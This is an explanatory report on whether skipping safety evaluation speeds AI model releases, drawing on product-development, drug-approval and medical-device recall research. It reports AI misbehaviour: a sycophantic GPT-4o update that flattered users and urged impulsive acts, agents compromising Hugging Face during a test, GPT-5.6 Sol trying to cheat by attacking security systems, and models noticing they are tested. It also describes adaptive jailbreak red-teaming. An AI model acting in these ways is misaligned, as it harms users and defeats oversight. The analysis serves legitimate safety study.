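# Does Skipping Safety Evaluation Before Release Get AI Models to Market Sooner?

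## What time to market means and what is checked before an AI release

Time to market is the time from the start of a product's development until it is first available to customers. Companies try to shorten it because a late product has fewer months on sale before something newer replaces it. *New Product Development* (Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho, 1996) cites a McKinsey study in which companies lost an average of 33% of after-tax profit when they shipped six months late, but only 3.5% when they overspent on development by 50%.

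Testing is an obvious step to skip to save time, since it comes late and adds no features. But writers on product development warn that a company that skips a step may have to complete or repeat it later, and the project can then take longer than if the company had done it at the usual point. *Time-To-Market Traps*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, a manual for product managers, says that skipping steps without comparing their total cost and benefit "will not save time". It advises dropping a step if the cost outweighs the benefit, which would justify dropping some tests.

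Developers of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, face this choice over safety evaluation. Safety evaluation means the tests a developer runs before release to learn whether a model can cause serious harm, whether it misbehaves and whether people can misuse it. A warning about manufactured goods may not apply to these models, because a company can change a model that runs on its own servers after customers have begun to use it.

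### Where the clock starts and stops

Companies measure time to market from different starting points. *Product Development Cycle*, an entry on a US government manufacturing website, measures it from the start of design or development work. Car makers start counting when they approve the product concept. Other firms wait until the project is fully staffed, which can be much later if the engineers are busy elsewhere. In *TVP*, a set of measures for managers of research and development, Fusfeld offers two starting points: the day a company identifies a customer's need, and the day it sets up a project to meet it.

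The choice of starting point can determine whether a company appears to have become faster. *Types of Time-To-Market*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, describes a company that halved the time from project approval to sale by moving more of the work ahead of the approval. The improvement disappeared once that work was counted.

Firms also differ on when time to market ends. They may measure it to the first unit shipped, to full production volume or to the first revenue, according to *Time To Market*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE.

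When measuring how skipping a test affects time to market, the choice of start date hardly matters, because the project begins on the same day with or without the test. The choice of end date does matter. If time to market ends at first release, skipping a test can lengthen it only when the missing work has to be done before release anyway. Problems after release don't count. For example, Cohen and colleagues describe a General Electric refrigerator with a new rotary compressor that failed in customers' homes. More than a million refrigerators needed recall and repair, but this did not lengthen the time to market because the refrigerator had already been released.

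Fusfeld says a key limitation of the measure is that it leaves out problems after launch, and that a team under pressure to meet a time target may cause more of them. One remedy is to keep measuring after the first sale. Hewlett-Packard tracked break-even time, which ends when a product has earned back what the company invested in it. But break-even time depends on prices and sales as well as on delay, and in a model by Cohen and colleagues, a firm that minimises it may launch too early.

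Time to lasting availability is a narrower measure than time to market and suits the question better. It is the time from the start of development until a version is on sale and stays on sale, including any period off the market. Suppose a developer could release a model in month 10 after a month of evaluation, but skips the evaluation and releases it in month 9. A month later a serious fault comes to light. The developer withdraws the model, spends two months repairing it and puts it back on sale in month 12. Skipping the evaluation has cut time to market from 10 months to 9, but raised time to lasting availability from 10 months to 12. If no fault had come to light, both would have been 9 months.

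The measure has its own weaknesses. It leaves out the month on sale before the withdrawal, which may have been valuable to the developer. It can also be applied only in hindsight, since nobody knows on release day whether a version will stay on the market. For software, "version" must be defined carefully, because in a rollback the developer replaces a new version with the earlier one, so customers lose the update but keep the product.

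### From pretraining to general release

A large language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from the AI company Anthropic, the data were public web pages, public and private datasets and text that other models had generated, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and their results.)

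Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the company scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weighting of these signals shapes how the finished model behaves, so changing it can introduce a fault that the previous version did not have.

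Evaluation overlaps with training. Anthropic tests snapshots of a model taken at various points in training, and some tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to show what the model could do without them. A test on an early snapshot can run while training continues, so it may not delay the release, but a test on the final version can only start once the model is finished, so it can.

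Next come the safeguards, the measures that reduce a risk the tests found. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers), and a later search of the records for abuse. Safeguards need testing too, and this is where work tends to loop back. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, tells of one such loop in the three weeks before that model's release on 17 November. The group, an outside tester of biological risks, tried an early variant with the classifiers switched off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated variant, and that one refused every request on the same task. (With the full production safeguards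 switched on, every variant had refused throughout.)

At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews a model's safeguards and can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under this framework, which is OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, for its hacking ability, so some of its checks came well before any customer was involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own staff could use the model only after it had passed a set of behaviour tests and after an initial period of restricted use.

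Many developers now release in stages, giving a product to a small group first and widening access as results come in. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. After building stronger safeguards, it offered a model of the same class to the general public as Claude Fable 5. A staged release has one date for the first customers and a later one for everybody else, so the old dispute over whether time to market ends at the first unit shipped or at full production applies here too.

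Testing continues after general release. In October 2026, OpenAI updated two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and published a separate safety report for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI also corrected that model's published scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had set up the original test incorrectly.

### What the checks look for

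Capability tests check whether a model could help someone who wanted to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands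 on the host computer.

Red teaming is a simulated attack on a model's safeguards, in which testers look for jailbreaks, or prompts that get past those safeguards. Some tests use a fixed list of hostile prompts. Others use an attacker, often another AI model, that changes its prompt after each refusal. In OpenAI's version of this adaptive test, the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model failed 1% of the time and the attempts were independent, its chance of passing a test with 100 attempts would be only 0.99^100, or about 37%. A test with few attempts can therefore make a weak safeguard look sound.

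Behaviour tests, which developers also call alignment tests, examine what a model does on its own, without a malicious user. OpenAI built one after its AI agents compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. The new test gave models very hard tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did. This is good evidence about the tested situation but weaker evidence about others. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Models can also show signs of detecting that they are being tested.

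Two further checks rely on people. In expert testing, which OpenAI staff call "vibe checks", experienced employees use a model and judge whether it responds as it should. In a small trial, or A/B test, the company gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one. This measures what users like, which may differ from what is good for them.

### Four meanings of "skipping"

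A company can skip evaluation in four ways, and they do not save the same amount of time.

A developer can also leave a test out altogether. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had run its usual tests, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, although company researchers were already working on related problems. Leaving out a test saves the time needed to run it and to make any repairs it would have prompted. The omission is also easy to miss when the developer has run many other tests.

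A company can test for less time, but it would probably have to drop the second round of testing. With half the time, SecureBio might still have found the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra but been unable to check the fix.

A company can test a model and then override the result. This saves only the time that further investigation and repair would have taken, because the company has already done the test. The GPT-4o update is also an example. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but users in the small trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began a rollback on 28 April. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when the user numbers look good.

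Finally, a company can test without publishing a report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI's framework, published in May, promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control over the AI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released three later models, including Astra, without tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law. It had published results for those models under its older Preparedness Framework.

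Withholding a report saves the time needed to write it but does not change how well the model has been tested. Forlini describes a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which would not take a model off sale. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category. When a developer publishes no assessment of a risk, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it kept the results to itself or never ran the test.

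## How a skipped step can add time in product development

Skipping a step can lengthen a project if the step would have caught a mistake and other people build on the mistake before anyone notices it. Researchers who simulate projects call this the rework cycle, where rework is work that a team must redo because someone found an error after the team had counted the work as finished. The idea goes back to a model of a shipbuilding project, which the consultant Kenneth Cooper described in 1980 and which informed the arbitration of a lawsuit over the project. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick published a model of software projects in 1991, and later researchers drew on both models.

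### The rework cycle

*Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes how a task moves through a development project. A team finishes the task and checks it. If the team finds a fault, it redoes the task and checks it again. If it misses the fault, it approves the task and passes it to the next phase, where other people build on it. Testers may discover the fault much later, for instance when a prototype chip short-circuits. They then have to work out with the designers what went wrong, the designers have to correct the design, and every phase in between has to repeat its share of the work. If nobody discovers the fault, the customer receives a faulty product.

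A small example shows how much time this can take. Suppose a project has two stages of 100 tasks each. One team does all the tasks, one per day, and gets 20 of the first 100 wrong. Each second-stage task builds on a different first-stage task, so each fault spoils one second-stage task. A five-day test between the stages would find all 20 faults.

With the test, the team spends 100 days on the first stage, 5 on the test, 20 on repairs and 100 on the second stage, for a total of 225 days. Without the test, it finds the faults only when it assembles the product after both stages. It then has to redo 20 tasks from each stage, which takes 40 days and brings the total to 240. Skipping the test saves 5 days of testing but adds 20 days of rework.

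Skipping the test instead shortens the project to 220 days if the second stage does not build on the first, because the team then has only the 20 original tasks to redo, however late it finds the faults. The outcome also changes if the faults stay hidden until the product is on sale.

| Days until first release | Second stage builds on the first | Second stage is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Test between the stages | 225 | 225 |
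| No test, faults found just before release | 240 | 220 |
| No test, faults found after release | 200 | 200 |

In the bottom row, the team still has to make the repairs, which no longer count towards time to market but may count towards time to lasting availability. Suppose the second stage builds on the first, customers find the faults 30 days after release, and the team withdraws the product for the 40 days it needs to repair both stages. The product is back on sale on day 270, which is 45 days later than if the team had run the test.

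The test doesn't have to be very good to be worth running. When the second stage builds on the first, a test that finds just 5 of the 20 faults takes no more time overall than skipping the test and finding all the faults late but still before release. But the example assumes that every day of rework delays the finish. In a larger project, repairs cause delay only if they fall on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. The example also assumes that every repair works. If the team got a fifth of its repairs wrong too, the 20 faults would lead to 4 more, then to about 1 more, and the team would make 25 repairs to the first stage in total.

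Managers may not see the delay coming, because a faulty task counts as finished until someone finds the fault. Kenneth Cooper writes in *The rework cycle* (1993) that a project managers report as 90% complete may be only 70% complete, and that it can then appear stuck at 90% for a long time. The figures in the example are similar. On day 180 of the version without a test, the team has finished 180 of its 200 tasks, or 90%. But 20 first-stage tasks are faulty, and so are about 16 of the 80 second-stage tasks built on them, so only about 144 tasks, or 72%, are sound.

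Ford and Sterman give two cases from chip makers. The first company planned a project at 34 weeks and allowed no time for rework. At the deadline, the project seemed to be 79% complete. Tests of the prototype then exposed major problems, the designers revised the chip, and tests of a second prototype found more. The project ended in week 81. The second company planned a chip at 39 weeks and took 69. Its weekly progress halved after the original deadline.

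These overruns are probably larger than the delay caused by finding faults late, because the plans were too short to begin with. Developers on the second chip told Ford and Sterman that the planning had been unrealistically optimistic and had assumed little or no rework. Also, neither chip had a matching project with earlier tests for comparison.

Ford and Sterman used a simulation, fitted to the second chip, to compare different amounts of overlap between phases. More overlap means that each phase starts work earlier on unfinished results from the one before. They assumed that people catch fewer faults as the overlap grows, because their interviews suggested this. At one manufacturer, an engineer expected to put off a failure analysis from the first prototype to the second, explaining, "We just don't have time to do it."

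In the simulation, 50% more overlap shortened the project by 22%, and a further 50% shortened it by only another 6%. With the first increase, the share of the project's work that reached customers with errors also rose from 5% to 6.7%. The project with weaker checks still finished sooner, which shows that missing more faults need not delay a release. The overlap probably saved most of the time, since the phases no longer waited for each other, but the simulation doesn't separate its effect from that of the weaker checks.

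### When dropping a step makes sense

In 1992 Merle Crawford, who favoured accelerating product development, warned that companies were doing it far more widely than was good for an industrial economy. He thought managers had heard a long list of its advantages and nothing about its limits, and he described several "hidden costs". Rework fits that description well, because a manager who cancels a test can see the time saved on the schedule at once, but the rework doesn't appear on any schedule until someone finds the fault.

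Preston Smith is more willing to cut steps. In the PDMA Handbook's *Time-To-Market Tools and Techniques*, he says that some steps add more to development time than to the product's market appeal, and that a company may want to change or remove them. He advises working out the costs and benefits with the other departments involved first, and deciding again for each project, because a step that isn't worth its time in one project may be worth it in the next.

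Whether skipping a test saves time can vary by project. In the two-stage example, the five-day test saves 20 days of rework if the second stage builds on the first, and none if it doesn't. A team following Smith's rule would keep the test in the first case and might drop it in the second.

The handbook's *Time-To-Market Is Not Free* puts the loss from each day of delay at under $1,000 for some projects and over $1 million, in pretax profit, for major projects at large companies. At $1 million a day, the five-day test costs $5 million in delay, but the 20 extra days of rework from skipping it cost $20 million, so the test is worth running. A high cost of delay favours skipping the test only if the rework can wait until after release and the product can stay on sale in the meantime.

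Companies have saved time by removing steps, and also by adding them. *Accelerating innovation* (Robert Cooper, 2021) describes a company that made a key component for machinery in the paper industry. Its products went through field trials of 8 to 14 months at customers' plants, and some needed repeat trials, which could bring the total to three years. A task force found more than a dozen causes of the delays, including too little technical testing before the trials, which often made them fail. After the company addressed these causes, it completed trials much faster and no longer had to repeat them. Cooper doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the extra testing.

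The same task force also reviewed the whole development process and removed unnecessary tasks. Danfoss, a Danish maker of industrial controls, did a similar review and over three years halved the time its major projects took from approval to launch. Cooper chose these cases to illustrate his advice, so they are not a fair sample of what happens when companies change their processes. Still, the field trials are a clear example of a cheap early test preventing the failure of a long, expensive one.

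### What fast projects have in common

In *Accelerating Adaptive Processes*, Eisenhardt and Tabrizi (1995) used data from many projects to compare two ways to develop a product quickly. In the first, which they call compression, a company treats development as a known series of steps and shortens it by overlapping the steps, involving suppliers and using computer-aided design. In the second, the "experiential" approach, the company assumes that it can't know all the steps in advance, so it repeatedly tests and revises a design.

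The researchers tested both ideas on 72 projects at computer companies in Europe, Asia and the United States. According to AcaWiki, a site that collects summaries of research papers, each of the 36 companies supplied data on one major and one minor project. The companies filled in a 107-page questionnaire, and the researchers then checked the answers at each firm.

Projects with extensive testing and many design revisions were faster, as were those with frequent milestones, a powerful leader and a team drawn from several departments. Compression was associated with speed only in mature parts of the industry, where products were more predictable. Planning and rewards for keeping to the schedule did not speed projects up, and the PDMA Handbook cites a later study by Swink in which rewards for speed generally slowed projects down. If these results carry over to frontier AI, the experiential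 findings are probably more relevant, because developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001), in *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, studied 29 completed software projects at 17 companies, including versions of the Netscape and Internet Explorer web browsers. They wanted to know whether projects did better with earlier feedback. For each project, they recorded how much of the final product's functionality existed when customers saw the first prototype and when they received the first beta, an unfinished but working version. The first beta contained 77% of the final functionality on average, with a range of 34% to 100%. Fourteen trade-press reviewers rated the products against their competitors on a scale from 1 to 7.

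Early feedback from customers accounted for more than a third of the variation in quality. Early technical feedback, which teams got when they first combined the parts of the program, accounted for only about 15%. MacCormack and his colleagues suggest that the companies understood software well but didn't know what customers wanted from a new kind of product.

The study measured quality, not development time, so it can't show that early feedback made projects faster. *Product-Development Practices That Work*, a related article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that early release to customers was not associated with lower productivity, even though teams might have had to throw away some early work. The findings also give some support to early release, since the most useful feedback came from customers who had an unfinished version. For an AI developer, that would be an argument for a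 staged release. It has little bearing on tests for serious harm, where the developer wants to find the problem before any customer does.

In a third group of studies, researchers tested whether faster projects are more successful. Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin (2013) combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Consequences of new product development speed*. The correlation between speed and overall success was 0.31, according to Cankurtaran's thesis, *Essays On Accelerated Product Development*. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) If the relationship were a straight line, differences in speed would account for about 10% of the differences in success (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

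A 2011 conference version of *Consequences of new product development speed* found that faster development was also associated with lower development costs and better timing of market entry, but not with better technical quality. The results varied greatly between studies, and sampling and measurement error explained only about 5% of the variation in the link between speed and overall success. Some of the links weakened or disappeared depending on how researchers chose the companies or measured speed.

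Going faster may also help less when a product is very new. In *New product development speed*, Chen, Reilly and Lynn (2012) surveyed 471 projects and found that the relationship between speed and success was linear when uncertainty was low, but curved when the technology was very new or conditions were turbulent. They attribute the curve to the extra cost of doing the work in less time, and conclude that a team should consider how fast it can go as well as how fast it needs to go.

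None of these studies compares projects that skipped a test with otherwise similar projects that ran it. In Eisenhardt and Tabrizi's sample, testing may have made projects faster by catching faults early. But a project that is going well has time left for tests, while a late one may drop them to catch up, so testing could be associated with speed without causing it. The bias could also run the other way, because difficult projects may need more tests and take longer anyway. Cankurtaran similarly notes that the meta-analysis data cannot show whether speed makes products successful or whether companies that are good at developing products also become fast.

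Even if extensive testing speeds up the average project, a particular test may waste time. The fast computer projects tested and redesigned repeatedly, so their teams could use what they learned from one version in the next. A team that tests only once, just before release, has much less opportunity to do that.

### Whether late faults cost more to fix

The case against skipping a step would be much stronger if faults always cost far more to fix late than early. Many software engineers believe they do. The best-known figures come from *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by Barry Boehm. In these figures, a faulty requirement that costs 1 unit to fix while the team is still writing the requirements costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. For large projects, Boehm's data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs showed increases of up to 100 times before delivery. His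 figures for small projects rose less steeply.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation they found to Boehm's book or related work. One 2004 report, for example, listed nine sets of figures as the results of studies, but only Boehm's came from actual project data, and four of the others were invented examples. The researchers also found other evidence of a steep rise. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that faults on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as they did early on, but neither company's raw data were available to check.

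Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects that 45 organisations ran between 2006 and 2014. Developers had logged their time to the minute and recorded when each fault entered the project and when they removed it. For each round of review or testing, the researchers divided the time the team spent by the number of faults it removed, so their figures include time spent finding faults as well as fixing them.

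The increases in repair time were small. A typical requirements fault took 13 minutes to fix during the requirements review, 33 minutes during integration testing and 24 minutes during system testing. A coding fault took 10 minutes in code review and 16 in acceptance testing, the last stage before delivery. The only statistically significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes in the requirements review and 24 in unit testing. Times for the slowest tenth of repairs didn't rise steeply either.

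These results are good evidence against a universal law that late faults take 50 or 100 times as much work to fix, but weaker evidence about what happens when a company skips its checks. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews and inspections, and they removed 44% of their faults before coding began. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days, and the data stop before delivery. Faults may still take much more work to fix in a large system or once customers have the product.

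The study also measured working time, while time to market is measured in calendar time. A developer might correct a fault in half an hour but then have to repeat a week of tests before release. The repair would add only half an hour to data like these but delay the product by a week.

Skipping a test can lengthen a project even if repair work grows much less with delay than Boehm reported. In the two-stage example, the test was worthwhile when late faults took twice as much work to repair as early ones. With 20 faults and a five-day test, the break-even point is an increase of 25%. Typical increases in the 171 projects fell both above and below this figure. For example, requirements faults took 85% more time to repair in system testing than in the first review, while design faults took 18% more. Most of these differences could have arisen by chance, so the data don't settle whether such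 a test would have saved time. Whether a test saves time depends on how long it takes, how many faults it finds, and how much later work those faults would spoil.

### Whether later work depends on a final safety evaluation

In the two-stage example, finding the faults late added time only because the second stage built on the first. A safety evaluation at the end of an AI project usually has no such stage after it. Once the model is trained, most of the remaining work is on safeguards, the system card and the release itself. If skipping the evaluation leaves a fault undetected, the developer can often make much the same repair later, perhaps with further training or a new classifier. Skipping the evaluation therefore tends to shorten time to market, as in the right-hand column of the table. If the fault is found only after release, the repair doesn't delay the release either, although the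 developer may have to withdraw or roll back the model.

Some work before release depends on the results of safety evaluation. A developer designs safeguards for the risks it knows about, so if it learns late that a model can help with a kind of attack it had not considered, it may have to redesign those safeguards. But redesigning them takes much less work than training the model.

Tests during training are closer to the left-hand column. Suppose a fault comes from a model's pretraining data. A developer that finds the fault in an early snapshot can correct it before post-training begins. If the developer finds it only in the finished model and has to go back to pretraining, it must repeat the post-training too. Skipping an early test could then delay the release by much more time than the test would have taken.

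Skipping the final evaluation can also cause rework in the developer's next project. OpenAI and Anthropic train new models partly on text from existing ones, as described earlier. Engineers may also use a model to write the code that trains and tests its successor. For example, a developer might release a model without testing whether it flatters users, then have it write thousands of example answers for training the next model. If the developer finds the problem before that training, it can discard the bad examples, but if it finds the problem afterwards, it may have to retrain the new model and repeat its tests.

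In that case the skipped evaluation would delay the second model, and the delay would not appear in a record of the first model's time to market. The delay is far from certain, because the developer might filter out the flattering answers for other reasons, or later training might remove the habit. Whether this matters much would depend on how often faults pass from one model to the next and how long they take to remove.

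To prevent this kind of rework, the developer has to evaluate the model before using it to build the next one, but not necessarily before releasing it. A company could release a model, evaluate it the following week, and still avoid the problem if it kept the model out of its own development work until the evaluation was done. If it uses a new model internally months before release, it needs the results that early too.

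## Whether products reviewed in a hurry are recalled more often

After release, a skipped check delays a product's lasting availability only if it let through a fault serious enough to take the product off the market. Most studies of development projects stop at release, so they rarely show how often this happens. But drug and medical device regulators publish warnings, withdrawals and recalls. Researchers have used these records to test whether products that had a hurried review, or little testing, cause more problems afterwards.

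### Drugs approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let the agency collect fees from drug companies in exchange for accepting deadlines. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments or treat conditions that have no satisfactory one, and 12 months for other drugs, cut to 10 in 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

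Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) showed in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the deadlines strongly affected when the agency approved drugs. Under the new rules, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines.

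Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already used this bunching in a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine. They reasoned that reviewers were more likely to have hurried the approvals that came just before a deadline. If hurry causes mistakes, those drugs should have more safety problems later. They counted the drugs that left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. This happened to 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the others.

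The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, also said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Those 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, far from the vast majority Throckmorton described, so the two sides probably classified approvals differently.

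Researchers often express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a problem were 15 to 85 in the first group and 5 to 95 in the second, a ratio of about 3.4. The uncorrected percentages give about 5.3. The correction changes the ratio this much because the corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other.

The 2011 study extended the comparison to 337 drugs approved up to 2007. It adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of drugs already approved for the same disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the problems arose at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey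 by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

### The FDA's reply and later studies

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the follow-up as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they object that it contained several clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the groups that could explain the result). After they corrected the data and added such variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

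Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, then analysed 219 drugs from an internal FDA database. Eleven of the drugs had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new black-box warnings. Neither the timing of the review nor the size of the clinical trials was associated with these problems. The researchers were FDA staff defending their own agency's reviews, though they probably had the better records. The study could have missed a moderate effect because there were so few withdrawals.

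The same study found that priority drugs, which have a shorter review deadline, were 3.51 times as likely as others to receive a new black-box warning. The shorter deadline may not explain the difference. In an article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the researchers point out that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept a greater inherent risk.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, an analysis of 222 products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, supports Carpenter. Products approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.90 times the rate of other products (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. A review may be short because the application is simple and the results are clear, so its length is a poor measure of hurry.

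*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) uses approval in December as a measure of hurry that depends less on the drug itself. Regulators around the world approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, apparently to finish pending reviews before the new year. In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease, although the American estimate was only borderline significant.

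The researchers then checked whether December drugs were different to begin with. They were no more novel than others, and in the American data the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how widely patients used each drug. Most tellingly, drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others. The excess appeared only among drugs that regulators actually approved in December, which suggests that it came from the rush rather than the kind of drug.

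Hurried review therefore probably causes some later safety problems, but the effect may be much smaller than the odds ratios of 3 to 7 in Carpenter's work. The effect also matters less for time on the market than those ratios suggest, because withdrawals are rare. In Canada, 22 (4.2%) of the 528 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 left the market, according to *How safe are new drugs*. Most safety problems lead to a new warning, and the drug stays on sale. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved through a faster route. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, but only 2 left the market for safety reasons.

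Suppose that 3% of drugs with an unhurried review are eventually withdrawn, and that a hurried review multiplies the odds of withdrawal by seven. About 18% of hurried drugs would be withdrawn, and the other 82% would have reached the market sooner and stayed there. That would mean serious harm to patients, but most of the companies would still have gained time.

### AI-enabled medical devices

Medical device records are closer to AI, and they concern missing tests rather than hurried reviews. Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which does not require companies to test a device on patients first. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls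 involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls.

Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Even so, 96.6% of the AI devices got through their first year without a recall. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall doesn't always keep a device off the market, since the FDA also counts corrections to devices that stay in use as recalls.

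Devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices the company had tested on existing patient data and 2.0 for those it had tested in a new trial. These averages appear to cover only the 60 recalled devices, so they measure how many times a recalled device was recalled, not how likely a device was to be recalled at all. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department said it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

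A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap, but it shrank after adjustment. Of the 903 devices followed up to August 2024, 43 were recalled, typically about 15 months after approval.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without a clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
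| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

In the raw data, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. Ren and colleagues then built a model that accounted for other features, including whether the device had hardware. In that model, a typical radiology device with hardware and no earlier safety reports had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap almost completely. Hardware had a much clearer effect, multiplying the rate of recall by about 4.5.

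### Other reasons for a recall

The hardware result illustrates a general problem with recall data. Products that receive less testing also differ in other ways, and those differences may cause the recalls. For example, a scanner has parts that can overheat or break, unlike a program that only reads its images. New kinds of product may also be riskier than copies of old ones, however well a company tests them.

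Company size is harder to interpret. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch faster. But a device used in more hospitals also has more users who might notice a fault, and a large company may have more staff to investigate complaints. Either could lead to more recalls even if the products were equally good.

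A recall also depends on someone looking for faults and connecting them with the product. Hass, Lutter and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, warn that drug withdrawals may reflect factors other than how safe a drug is. Such factors can hide or exaggerate the effect of skipped tests. A company that tests little before release may also monitor its product little afterwards, and would then have a clean record partly because it didn't look for faults.

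### Fast development without skipped trials

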